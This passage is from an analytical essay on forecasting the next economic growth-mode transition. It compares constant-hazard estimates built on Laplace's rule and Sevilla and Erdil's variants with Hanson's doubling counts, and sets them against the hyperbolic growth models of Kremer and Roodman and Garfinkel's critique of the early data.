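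which falls towards one half as the trials become shorter. The seismologists have the same data and use the same rule, and they disagree only because they have cut the decade into different numbers of pieces.

The disagreement comes from the rule's prior, which is uniform over the chance of success per trial. Under this prior, the probability of a decade without an earthquake is 1 in 2 if a trial lasts a decade, but only 1 in 11 if it lasts a year. Choosing a shorter trial therefore means assuming, before looking at any data, that earthquakes are more frequent.

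Sevilla and Erdil remove the trials altogether. They treat events as arriving at a constant but unknown rate in continuous time and begin with the 1/r prior. After S events in an observed period T, the chance of no events in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

This formula has been called a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. With two transitions and 26.4 doublings, it is exactly the predictive formula for growth modes. It depends on t and T only through their ratio, so it gives the same answer whether one measures growth in doublings or tenfold increases.

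When S is zero, the exponent is also zero, so the formula gives a 100 percent chance that no event ever occurs. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one "virtual success", an event that never happened but is counted as if it had. After a period of length T without an event, there is then an even chance of another T without one. Laplace's original rule gives the same result if the trials are made infinitely short. So does giving a wait of k steps an initial weight proportional to 1/k², which is roughly what a preference for simple descriptions implies.

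Adding the virtual success only when there are no real successes gives a record with none the same forecast as a record with one. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend always adding it, which changes the exponent from S to S + 1.

For growth modes, adding one imaginary event raises the number of transitions from two to three. The probability of no transition within x doublings becomes (1 + x/26.4)^(−3), so the chance of a transition within two doublings rises from 14 to 20 percent, and the median wait drops from 10.9 to 6.9 doublings. With two real events and 26 doublings of data, the size of a trial matters much less than the imaginary event. Ordinary Laplace with one-doubling trials gives the same results as the continuous formula, 20 percent for two doublings and 41 percent for five.

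### When to drop the first event

Some records begin with an event because the researcher chose to start them there. Sevilla and Erdil's example is a list of the three pandemics that each killed more than 3 percent of the world's population, starting with the Antonine Plague of the second century. Nobody knows how far back the sources would have recorded such a pandemic, so the observed period has to start with that plague. The period would then begin with a pandemic whatever the true rate, so the first one cannot be evidence about the rate. The rule is to count only the two later pandemics.

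The estimate has to exclude the start of foraging, even if one calls it a transition, because Hanson's series begins there by construction, so the count stays at two. Including it would wrongly raise the maximum-likelihood rate to 3/26.4, or 11.4 percent. The start of farming counts because the record includes 8.9 doublings before it, but a forecaster who distrusted the foraging data and began with farming would have to drop that transition too.

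Another of Sevilla and Erdil's examples closely resembles the growth record. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. The 2010 earthquake starts the record and is not counted as an event, so there are two completed gaps, of four years and one year, and an unfinished gap of seven years up to 2022. The exposure is 12 years with two events, and the chance of no such earthquake in the following 7.5 years is (12/19.5)², or 38 percent.

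This worked example uses the bare 1/r prior. The rule Sevilla and Erdil recommend in their summary includes the virtual success, which would turn the square into a cube and lower the chance to 23 percent. Ordinary Laplace with monthly trials gives 24 percent. The difference shrinks as events accumulate. When Sevilla and Erdil go back to 1906 and use 14 earthquakes, the 1/r prior gives 44 percent and Laplace with yearly trials gives 40 percent. Growth modes, like the shorter earthquake record, provide few events, so the choice of rule still matters a great deal.

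### Whether the extra event belongs in the growth record

Adding a virtual success is equivalent to changing the prior. Multiplying the likelihood r² exp(−26.4r) by a flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal differences in r, leaves r² in place, where a 1/r prior would reduce it to r. The posterior is then the gamma distribution for three events. A flat prior gives the range from 10 to 20 percent ten times as much weight as the range from 1 to 2 percent, which brings the forecast forward.

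Textbooks differ on which of these priors represents having no data. On Joyce's account, the 1/r prior contains no events. In the University of Helsinki notes, the count is one lower for the same prior. There, a gamma prior with event parameter α corresponds to α − 1 earlier observations, so the flat prior is the one with none.

Independence from units is not a reason to prefer 1/r to a flat prior, because both have it. A flat prior is also improper, so it has no fixed total, and a change of units only multiplies it by a constant that cancels when the posterior is normalized. The formula it gives, with an exponent of 3, still depends only on the ratio of x to 26.4. The stronger argument for 1/r is that it treats the rate and its inverse, the mean wait, in the same way. Someone who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other, yet a prior that is flat in the rate is far from flat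 in the mean wait.

A third option is a rule from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which derives the prior from the amount of information about r that the data should yield on average. Rodríguez points out that this expected information depends on the censoring scheme, meaning how the observer decides when to stop. The rule gives 1/r if the observer planned to watch until a fixed number of transitions had occurred, and 1/√r if the plan was to watch for a fixed number of doublings. The 1/√r prior adds half an event, which puts the median at 8.4 doublings. Nobody planned the history of economic growth as an experiment, so there is no fact about which scheme applies.

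Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes forecasts "aggressive" by making low rates artificially unlikely. They say the rule gives poor guidance where there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is too short to outweigh the prior. They also mention a possible defence, which is that adding the virtual success has the same effect as assuming that an observer is equally likely to live at any point in the interval between events. This assumption is hard to accept when time is measured in doublings, because when people lived near subsistence, the later doublings of a phase contained far more people than the early ones.

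The main reason for adding the virtual success was to handle records with no events, but the growth record has two events. This favours leaving the virtual success out and using the median of 10.9 doublings, but not strongly enough to dismiss 6.9, since both figures come from reasonable ways of expressing ignorance. The following table compares all the methods. All its figures are calculated from the lengths of 8.9, 7.5 and 10 doublings or from Erdil's rounded rate.

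| Method | Transition within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed phases only, rate fixed at 12.2% | 22% | 46% | 5.7 doublings |
| Erdil's rounded rate, fixed at 10% | 18% | 39% | 6.9 doublings |
| Maximum likelihood, rate fixed at 7.6% | 14% | 32% | 9.1 doublings |
| Unknown rate, 1/r prior | 14% | 29% | 10.9 doublings |
| Unknown rate, 1/√r prior | 17% | 35% | 8.4 doublings |
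| Unknown rate, one virtual success | 20% | 41% | 6.9 doublings |

Erdil's rounded rate and the virtual success give the same median by coincidence. The rounded rate stays at 10 percent, whereas the effective hazard with the virtual success starts at 11.4 percent and then falls, which makes long waits more likely. The industrial phase has a 10 percent chance of lasting another 30 doublings with the virtual success, and a 5 percent chance with the rounded rate.

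### How little two transitions establish

Rodríguez gives a standard approximation for the variance of the estimated hazard: the number of events divided by the square of the exposure. For growth modes, this makes the standard error √2/26.4, or 5.4 percentage points, on an estimate of 7.6 percent per doubling. The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, would run from −3 to 18 percent per doubling. This interval includes negative hazards, which are impossible, because the approximation assumes a large sample and there are only two events.

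The gamma distribution gives a usable interval. With the 1/r prior, the probability that the true rate lies below some value c is

1 − (1 + 26.4c) exp(−26.4c)

The posterior probability that the rate is below c is 2.5 percent when c is 0.0092 and 97.5 percent when c is 0.211. If the model and the prior are right, the true rate therefore has a 95 percent probability of being between 0.9 and 21 percent per doubling. The upper end of this 95 percent credible interval is 23 times the lower end.

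At the upper end, the median wait is 3.3 doublings, or 66 years if output doubles every 20 years, and the chance of a transition in the next five doublings is 65 percent. At the lower end, the median wait is 76 doublings, or about 1,500 years, and the chance is less than 5 percent. The forecast of 29 percent averages over this whole range. Even the middle half of the distribution runs from 3.6 to 10.2 percent, with Erdil's rounded figure near the top. Adding a virtual success raises the 95 percent interval to between 2.3 and 27 percent, but the upper end is still more than ten times the lower end.

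Waiting longer without a transition would do little to reduce the estimate's proportional error. Rocke's (2024) lecture slides, *Basic Quantities and Models*, give the large-sample variance as the squared hazard divided by the number of completed cases, so unfinished cases affect the estimate but not its proportional error. With two completed phases, that error is roughly 71 percent of the estimate. Another 20 doublings without a transition would lower the estimated rate to 4.3 percent but leave the proportional error unchanged. A third transition would reduce the error only to about 58 percent, and reducing it to 20 percent would take 25 transitions in all.

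## How many phases and how many doublings to count

The calculation of the 71 percent error takes the lengths of the three phases as given. Those lengths depend on when each phase began, how large the economy was at the time, and which changes in growth count as transitions. Some of these choices matter much less than they seem to. For example, moving the boundary between two phases only shifts doublings from one to the other, so the total exposure and the forecast stay the same.

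Hanson's two fits divide history differently, but both give a total of 25.7 doublings up to 2000. Counting directly from the first and last points of his series gives 25.4. Growth since 2000 brings this to about 26.6, close to the 26.4 that Erdil's figures imply.

### When industry began

Proposed dates for the start of industry span almost three centuries. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an early announcement of his results, Hanson (1998) wrote that the current mode had lasted about a century. His later fits with four terms give 1730 or 1903, depending on whether the unnamed 58-year term counts as industry. With the CES form, the date is 2020. It was 2019 when Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, replied to a reader, Hal Finney, who had at first taken it for a typing error. *A note on historical economic growth* puts the start of the modern phase about 200 years ago, as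 Erdil does.

Erdil attributes the late CES date to geography. Industry spread from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe and later to Japan, so a single curve for the whole world combines many local transitions into one slow one.

If farming lasted until 2020, it contained about 17 doublings of actual output, and industry has had only a third of one. The total number of doublings is the same, so the forecast doesn't change unless we also change what we count. Hanson's alternative counts the doublings of each mode's own term while that term dominates. By that count, industry has completed about one doubling since 2020, with a doubling time of 6.3 years. With 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.6 for farming, the chance of a transition within two more doublings is 20 percent, and those two would take only 13 years. The world economy has grown far more slowly than that since 2020,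 so doublings of actual output are a safer count.

### The doublings since 1700

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) joins three sources into one series. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward, growth rates from the Maddison Project for 1820 to 1990, and growth rates from Maddison's own earlier work for the year 1 to 1820. The sources use different prices, so their dollar amounts can't be compared directly, but their growth rates can be chained together.

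Maddison's and the World Bank's world totals together form a similar chain. In 1990 dollars, Maddison puts world output at $371 billion in 1700, $695 billion in 1820 and $26.6 trillion in 1989. The rise from 1700 to 1989 is about 72-fold, or 6.2 doublings. The World Bank's figures, in 2021 dollars, rise from $59.8 trillion in 1990 to $180 trillion in 2025, which adds 1.6 doublings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). A year at that rate would add 0.04 of a doubling, and output would take about 23 years to double.

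The table gives the count from each possible start to 2026. The last column uses De Long's preferred series up to 2000, including his fourfold adjustment for new goods, and World Bank growth figures after that.

| Start of industry | Doublings by 2026, conventional GDP | Doublings by 2026, with De Long's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 1730 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| 1820 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| 1903 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
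| 2020 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Erdil doesn't explain how he arrived at 10. The figure matches the adjusted count from 1700, and Hanson's 9.2 doublings plus the one after 2000. It fits less well with Erdil's statement that the phase is about 200 years old, since even the adjusted series has only 8.7 doublings since 1820. Most of the gap between 10 and the conventional count therefore comes from the new-goods adjustment, and most of the rest comes from a later starting date.

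One reason to leave the adjustment out is that De Long applies it only from 1800, although people in the farming era also gained whole classes of goods, such as metal tools and books. Adjusting only the industrial phase makes it look longer than the others. When De Long reprinted the paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he also wrote that his thinking on a number of issues had changed since 1998.

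Conventional figures are uncertain too, though the errors are small when measured in doublings. Later revisions raise Maddison's estimate of European output in 1700 by roughly half, but this removes only about 0.2 of a doubling from the world count. The economic historian Jutta Bolt, presenting an update of the Maddison Project, concluded that Maddison's 1990 price benchmark still gives the most plausible results.

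Counting 7 or 7.8 doublings for industry instead of 10 raises the chance of a transition within the next two doublings from 14 to 15 percent. The disagreement over the count therefore has little effect on this forecast.

### How large the foraging economy was at the start

Erdil notes that foraging may have begun around 200,000 B.C. instead of two million B.C. The effect on the forecast depends on the population at the later date. If it was still about ten thousand, foraging contained the same 8.9 doublings, so the forecast stays the same even though the doubling time falls from 224,000 years to about 22,000.

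Counting only the last 200,000 years as exposure does change the forecast if the population grew as Hanson supposed. That could be right if earlier human species could not farm, because a period in which a transition was impossible should not count. Foraging then contains only 0.9 doublings, the chance of a transition within two doublings rises to 19 percent, and the median wait falls to 7.6 doublings.

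Another alternative is to use De Long's original series, which begins with 125,000 people in one million B.C. and leaves about 5.5 doublings before 5000 B.C. The chance of a transition within two doublings is then 15 percent.

Agreement between datasets is weak evidence that their early figures are right. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review published with the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that only two estimates of long-run world GDP, De Long's and the Maddison Project's, came close to best practice. For dates before 1500, Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. De Long's figures back to 10,000 B.C. come from the same atlas by way of Kremer. De Long warned that similar estimates are not necessarily correct.

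He also mentions that one estimate of the population around 5000 B.C. is some eight times higher than the others. An eightfold difference is three doublings, and 5000 B.C. is close to Hanson's boundary between foraging and farming, so accepting the estimate would move three doublings from farming to foraging. Foraging would then contain 11.9 doublings and farming 4.5, so the two counts would no longer be similar, but the forecast would not change.

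### Which other changes could count as transitions

Adding a transition changes the forecast much more than moving a date does. The most obvious candidate is the unnamed 58-year mode, which lasted 3.2 doublings. Counting it separately raises the number of completed phases to three but hardly changes the total exposure, because its doublings were already in the record. The chance of a transition within two doublings rises to 20 percent, almost the same effect as adding the virtual success that Sevilla and Erdil recommend.

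There are good reasons to reject it. It matches nothing in history, it disappears once the model allows a gradual transition, and Hanson judged the need for a fourth term by eye. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on long-run growth, complains that Hanson's paper, like most of the literature, lacks a systematic measure of how well a model fits.

The definition of a transition also matters. Growth becomes 15 times faster from farming to the 58-year mode, and another four times faster from there to industry. Erdil thinks a new phase would almost certainly grow at least three times as fast as the present one, and both steps meet that threshold. But anyone who counts both as transitions should expect the next one to be of that kind too. The 20 percent forecast then includes accelerations as small as fourfold, whereas Hanson had in mind an economy that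 doubles in weeks.

Fewer transitions qualify if growth must accelerate at least a hundredfold. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, but an industrial economy that doubles every 20 years grows only about 45 times as fast as a farming economy. Industry reaches a hundredfold acceleration only if we use the CES curve's extrapolated doubling time. If we count only observed hundredfold accelerations, there has been one transition in 26.4 doublings, and the chance of another within two doublings falls to 7 percent.

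The rise of cities may also count as a change of growth mode, and Hanson cites economists who modelled it as one. In De Long's series, output grew between 10,000 and 5000 B.C. at a rate that would double it in about 11,000 years. Between 5000 and 1000 B.C., it doubled about every 1,100 years. Early farming economies therefore appear to have grown about 20 times faster than foraging economies and ten times slower than later ones. Early farming could be a separate phase, though output grew by only half a doubling during it. The evidence is poor because it depends on the disputed population figure for 5000 B.C.

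### Brains and earlier biological transitions

Hanson's brain mode rests on two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume relative to body size, which he defines as brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million years. Maximum brain size grows at the combined rate:

1/50 + (2/3)/70 = 0.0295 doublings per million years

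This is one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 since animals became common in the fossil record 550 million years ago.

Including the brain-growth phase adds one transition, from growing brains to foraging, and 16 doublings of exposure. The chance of a new transition within two doublings falls only slightly, to 13 percent, because 16 is close to the current average exposure of 13.2 doublings per transition. An additional phase raises the estimated rate if it is shorter than this average and lowers it if it is longer.

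Hanson begins his sequence of growth modes with the growth of the largest animal brains, because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* also starts there. Counting this phase gives him a third acceleration of more than a hundredfold, since foragers doubled their output about 150 times as fast as brains had doubled in size.

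There is no obvious way to equate a doubling of brain size with a doubling of output. Even the count of 16 depends on what is measured. The same fossil trends contain about 8 doublings of body mass and 11 of relative brain size, and using 8 would make this phase look very similar to foraging and farming. The forecast would be between 13 and 16 percent with all three counts, but only because the model treats every kind of doubling as equivalent.

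In the discussion below his essay, Erdil goes back further and suggests that the origin of life about four billion years ago, the Cambrian explosion of animal life about 500 million years ago, and the emergence of general intelligence about a million years ago were also abrupt changes. He left them out of the calculation because too little is known about them. He also gives a physical reason for caution. Aluminium vapour cooled from 3,000 kelvin to nearly absolute zero condenses, freezes and then becomes superconducting. The first two phase transitions change how the atoms are arranged, while the third changes how the metal carries electricity. Transitions in one system can therefore involve quite different properties, and the same could be true of a sequence from the first cells to factories.

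These early cases also have a selection problem. Nobody could count them unless life and intelligence had already appeared, so the fact that they happened on Earth is weak evidence about how often such events happen.

### How the choices change the forecast

All the forecasts below use the 1/r prior without a virtual success. They keep Erdil's counts of 8.9, 7.5 and 10 unless the table indicates otherwise.

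| Choice | Completed transitions | Exposure (doublings) | Within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median wait (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's counts | 2 | 26.4 | 14% | 29% | 10.9 |
| Industry has had 7 doublings | 2 | 23.4 | 15% | 32% | 9.7 |
| Foraging starts with De Long's first figure | 2 | 23.0 | 15% | 33% | 9.5 |
| Foraging starts in 200,000 B.C., at Hanson's growth rate | 2 | 18.4 | 19% | 38% | 7.6 |
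| Brain growth added | 3 | 42.4 | 13% | 28% | 11.0 |
| Hanson's four-term fit | 3 | 25.7 | 20% | 41% | 6.7 |
| Four-term fit, with cities as another transition | 4 | 25.7 | 26% | 51% | 4.9 |
| Record starts with farming | 1 | 17.5 | 10% | 22% | 17.5 |
| Only observed hundredfold accelerations count | 1 | 26.4 | 7% | 16% | 26.4 |

With two transitions, the chance of another within two doublings stays between 14 and 19 percent, even if nearly all of the foraging era's doublings are removed from the count. Poor data on early populations therefore matter little to anyone who accepts the model and the usual two transitions. The number of transitions counted has a larger effect. It depends on what kind of change is being forecast, so better population figures alone would not settle it.

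This stability is not evidence that the model is true, because every row assumes a constant hazard per doubling and treats the phases as cases of the same thing. If those assumptions are wrong, all the forecasts are wrong. A formula that uses only two totals would be just as stable if the events it counts were unrelated.

### Whether the phases are cases of one thing

A commenter on Erdil's essay objected that Erdil had pointed to just two events in all of human history. The commenter feared that calling them "phase shifts" made it easier to believe in a simple underlying process. "Epochs" or "periods" would suggest this less. Two changes can be equally important without having related causes, and if they are unrelated, there is no reason for a third to follow the same law. The commenter added that the futurist Ray Kurzweil at least extrapolates from several technological trends with dozens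 of data points each, and many people consider even that naive.

Erdil agreed that the essay did not contain enough evidence to justify the word "phase", and said that he relied on more detailed history. For example, growth took off late in China and India despite their large populations, which he thinks fits a new mode spreading from one place better than it fits continuous acceleration. But he denied offering a common explanation of the transitions, saying that he had used only the number of doublings in each phase.

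Erdil's main defence was that every forecast needs a model. He argued that assuming present growth will continue is also a model, and a standard one in macroeconomics, where productivity grows at a fixed average rate with random shocks. Thousands of years of data contradict it, because the average rate has changed enormously. He also replied that Kurzweil's trends measure particular technologies, whose connection with an economic transformation is doubtful.

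The defence works against anyone who would assume steady growth, but it doesn't answer the objection. Using only the numbers of doublings still means pooling them to estimate a single rate, which assumes that the phases are similar. However, the commenter asks for too much in one respect. The model requires the three phases to have the same rate per doubling, whatever the causes, and events with unrelated causes can occur at a steady overall rate, as fatal accidents do in a large city. Whether the phases do share a rate is almost impossible to check with one completed observation from each of two phases.

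If the objection is entirely right and foraging and farming are irrelevant to industry, the record consists of ten doublings without a transition. Sevilla and Erdil's rule, which needs its virtual success here, then gives a 10/(10 + x) chance of going another x doublings without one. The chance of a transition is 17 percent within two doublings and 33 percent within five, and the median wait is ten doublings. These figures are close to Erdil's, although the calculation does not use earlier phases.

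The reference class therefore affects the numbers less than it seems to. It is more important for showing that such transitions can happen at all, which we assume when we add the virtual success. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether farming and industry had related causes.

### Whether the phases were chosen because they look alike

Hanson acknowledges that regularities in his data suggested treating the growth in each mode as similar, but several of his choices helped produce those regularities. Replacing De Long's earliest population figures raised foraging from about 5.5 doublings to 8.9, close to farming's 7.6. He had good reason to replace them, but the resemblance depends on the change. His preferred fit also removes the mode with 3.2 doublings, and he sets aside the brain mode, which has 16, as not directly comparable. Across all four completed modes, the number of doublings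 varies by a factor of five.

None of this shows that Hanson picked the phases to make them match. Foraging, farming and industry were standard divisions of history long before his paper, and he published both the figures that fit and those that don't.

The constant-hazard estimate is less affected by this problem than Hanson's own forecasts, because it does not require the phases to be alike and is compatible even with a spread from 3.2 to 16 doublings. Selection distorts the estimate more when it affects the number of transitions counted. Historians remember farming and industry because growth became so much faster afterwards, but smaller accelerations are easy to leave out. Adding two of them, the 58-year mode and the rise of cities, cuts the median wait from 10.9 doublings to 4.9.

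## Whether history shows separate modes at all

All of these counts are meaningful only if growth came in separate modes. If growth has been accelerating all along, farming and industry are stretches of a single curve, and there are no separate modes that could have a fixed chance of ending with each doubling of the economy. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, the speed of the modern economy could come from either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode.

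### Growth that rises with output

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate depends on how large the economy already is:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. When B is zero, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. When B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. With any positive B, the growth rate rises as output grows, without a separate event to cause it.

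With B = 0.55, each doubling raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes 32 percent less time. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 years and the one after that 9.3. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. Solving the equation gives

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

where T is the date at which output becomes infinite. That date always lies 1/(B × current growth rate) years ahead. Nobody in the debate expects infinite output. Those who use the equation take it to describe growth until physical limits intervene, and they disagree about how soon that would be.

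The idea is older than Hanson's growth modes. As Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this equation in 1960 to 2,000 years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year. Growth can also keep accelerating without output ever becoming infinite, as in a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee.

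Michael Kremer, whose population figures De Long used, gave the best-known explanation in 1993. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so a larger population produces more ideas and everyone benefits from all of them. Kremer therefore assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to population, P:

growth rate of technology = gP

He also assumed, following Malthus, that better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer, so population growth is proportional to the growth of technology:

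growth rate of population = c × growth rate of technology = cgP

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. While people live near subsistence, output is proportional to population and follows the same law. The model can also accommodate the slowdown since the 1960s. Once people in richer countries began having fewer children, better technology no longer brought faster population growth, and the feedback weakened.

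Kremer tested the mechanism on societies that had long been isolated from one another, asking whether those with larger initial populations had faster technological progress. Erdil thinks that population explains only a small part of the differences between societies. Industry began in Britain and the Netherlands rather than in more populous countries such as France, Spain, China or India. The comparison within Europe doesn't count against Kremer's mechanism, which concerns people who share ideas, because Europeans constantly borrowed from their neighbours. But these examples do show that population alone can't explain where the Industrial Revolution began, or why it took so long to reach countries with hundreds of millions of people.

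### Roodman's stochastic model

Earlier researchers mostly drew a hyperbolic curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself. He describes his model informally as

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

The term δ covers steady gains or losses that do not depend on the economy's size, such as depreciation. The term ε is a random shock at each moment. Because growth depends on size, a shock has lasting effects. Roodman's example is an epidemic or a change of climate that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model gives a probability distribution for output at every later date, and Roodman chose the parameters that made the recorded series most probable.

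Using estimates of world product from 10,000 B.C. onward, Roodman found B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.45 to 0.65. This rules out both zero, the value for a single exponential over the whole period, and Kremer's value of 1. It does not rule out several exponentials with jumps between them, because Roodman's main comparison is with a constant growth rate, which Hanson also rejects.

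Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model has a median explosion year of 2047 and gives a probability of about 10^−69 that no explosion ever happens. That figure assumes the equation is exactly right, so it is almost no guide to the real world. Roodman notes that infinite output contradicts the laws of physics. He suggests, more modestly, that output may yet rise enormously or that the world economy may collapse after exhausting something it depends on. Either way, he thinks the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

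The model fits recent history poorly. Erdil points out that it underestimates growth after about 1820 and overestimates it after about 1990. A simple calculation that leaves out shocks and δ reproduces the overestimate. A curve with B = 0.55 that explodes in 2047 must already have been growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent between 2000 and 2019. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate. If the same curve started from the actual growth rate, it would explode around 2069.

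Roodman also reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions his model predicts. In a well-calibrated model, only a fifth would fall there, so the predicted ranges are probably too wide. A separate problem is that the errors stayed on one side for decades after 1990, although the model treats each shock as independent of the last.

Roodman's strongest argument is theoretical. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Yet income per head in the United States has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year, while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Roodman finds no simple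 theory that explains this steadiness, so he leaves open whether it is a temporary departure from the long acceleration. A growth-mode model predicts steady growth because it assumes it, so it does not explain the steadiness either.

### How steps can resemble a slope

Roodman describes Hanson's sum of exponentials as unique in the literature. Taken literally, it implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and that they became noticeable at different times because they started from different levels and grew at different rates. Hanson used the curve as a description and did not defend the literal reading as a theory of history.

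Roodman also notes that a long enough series of Hanson's modes would itself end in a singularity. Suppose the first mode has a doubling time of 20 years, every mode lasts eight doublings, and each grows a hundred times faster than the one before. The first mode then lasts 160 years, the second lasts 1.6 years, and all later modes together take about six days. Although growth within each mode is exponential, growth over the whole sequence is faster than exponential.

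The two accounts can therefore agree about the distant past but disagree about how it unfolded. Between the middle of foraging and the middle of farming, output doubled 8.2 times by Erdil's counts, and growth became about 246 times faster. A smooth curve would need B = 0.97 to produce that change. Between the middle of farming and the middle of industry so far, output doubled 8.75 times and growth became about 45 times faster, which would require B = 0.63.

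The value for industry is not far from Roodman's 0.55, so a smooth curve can account for most of the acceleration since farming began. It fits the arrival of farming much less well. With B = 0.55, growth should have become only about 23 times faster between foraging and farming, a tenth of the change in Hanson's figures. Those figures depend on three population estimates for two million years, but they support the view of one commenter on Erdil's essay, who accepted farming as a fairly clear change of phase and thought that industry might be just the latest part of an acceleration that began around 10,000 B.C.

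We have a simple reason to expect a break in growth when farming began. Total food is the food people find plus the food they produce, so farming could overtake foraging as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Economists have also tried to explain the shift to industry, but their explanations are less simple. Many of the models Roodman surveys contain two kinds of production, such as agriculture and manufacturing, and people shift their labour or investment from one to the other. A more unified model by Becker, Murphy and Tamura emphasises the accumulation of human capital, meaning people's skills and education. It has separate low-income and high-income equilibria, so luck could affect the course of history.

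If farming was a real transition and industry was not, the constant-hazard estimate has only one transition, instead of two, in 26.4 doublings. That is the same record as counting only observed hundredfold accelerations, and it gives a 7 percent chance of another transition within two doublings. But this forecast would be hard to interpret, because growth would also be accelerating between transitions.

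### What the early data can support

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly became faster in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no sign that it had followed this hyperbolic trend before then. In his view, a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration.

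Most of Garfinkel's case concerns the quality of the figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before. Most showed no clear hyperbolic pattern, and the best-grounded ones were at least weakly in tension with it. He concludes that we know very little about growth rates before modern times.

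A commenter on the essay pointed out that errors in the estimates could easily create or hide an acceleration. Standard estimates have the world growing considerably faster between A.D. 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. But an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of A.D. 1 could invalidate the comparison, and real errors may be larger. If output doubled every thousand years, it doubled only one and a half times between A.D. 1 and 1500. An error of that size is 0.58 of a doubling, so it would change measured growth over the period by more than a third, and would change measured growth before A.D. 1 in the opposite direction.

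The commenter accepted this criticism but argued that removing the figures for A.D. 1 to 1500 takes away some of the best evidence against acceleration as well as evidence for it. The remaining data show very slow growth in the distant past and clear acceleration since 1500, both of which are compatible with a smooth curve. The commenter also distrusted the archaeological series, because radiocarbon dates may be a poor guide to population when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

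Garfinkel also criticized Kremer's model because estimating one of its main parameters from more recent data can remove the hyperbolic prediction, so the result depends on the method of estimation. His reading on the history of agriculture further suggested that the model overstates innovation's role in premodern growth. If early populations rose mainly because farmers cleared more land or the climate improved, a larger population need not have produced faster growth.

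Another commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objected that nobody could properly test the claim as Garfinkel had worded it. Growth that "tended to be roughly proportional" to output is compatible with almost any record unless someone specifies how large the random departures can be. The discussion also covered the difference between B = 1, which means growth in exact proportion to output, and any positive B. Evidence against B = 1 does not count against the weaker acceleration that Roodman estimated, and his result excludes B = 1.

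In an addendum, Garfinkel explained why he still finds a phase transition plausible. Industrial economies differ from farming economies in several ways, and many of those differences seem to have appeared within the same few centuries. Historians often describe them as causing one another, in something like a chain reaction, but he finds neither their diagrams of cause and effect nor a larger population a satisfying explanation. Still, he did not consider the phase-transition story much more likely than a noisy hyperbolic one.

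The same bad data also weaken Hanson's account, because they are too poor to show whether growth between 10,000 B.C. and 1500 was accelerating or steady. Garfinkel thinks that growth in each earlier era may have been irregular but held below some maximum rate, and that climate and human evolution explain most changes in population before farming. The constant-hazard calculation can still work if growth was irregular, because it uses only the number of doublings between the start and end of a phase, but it does assume that the phases had real ends.

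### Whether a mixture of exponentials fits worse

The debate over model fit continued in the comments on Erdil's essay. Erdil called the hyperbolic model obviously wrong and asked why it was popular. His main evidence was that income per head in Britain and the United States had followed a roughly constant trend for two centuries, whereas a hyperbolic model predicts acceleration.

A commenter who had tried fitting both kinds of model disagreed. Income per head in Britain was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew by 0.8 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 1.6 percent in the twentieth. The growth rate doubled, and the commenter conceded that a hyperbolic model would have predicted an increase closer to fourfold. The slowdown since about 1960 is even stronger evidence against the hyperbolic model. Erdil thought that this slowdown might partly be a failure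 to measure new kinds of goods, and gave a 20 percent chance that growth had not slowed at all. If he is right, one of the best pieces of evidence against the hyperbolic model is weaker.

The commenter's main complaint was that a mixture of exponentials has too much freedom. Hanson's CES curve has eight adjustable parameters, so it can follow many wiggles in the data that have no common cause. Having eight uncertain parameters also spreads prior probability over many possible curves, so each one starts with little. When the commenter tried fitting the data, the best parameters were completely different for each population studied, and a curve fitted up to one date predicted the next century badly.

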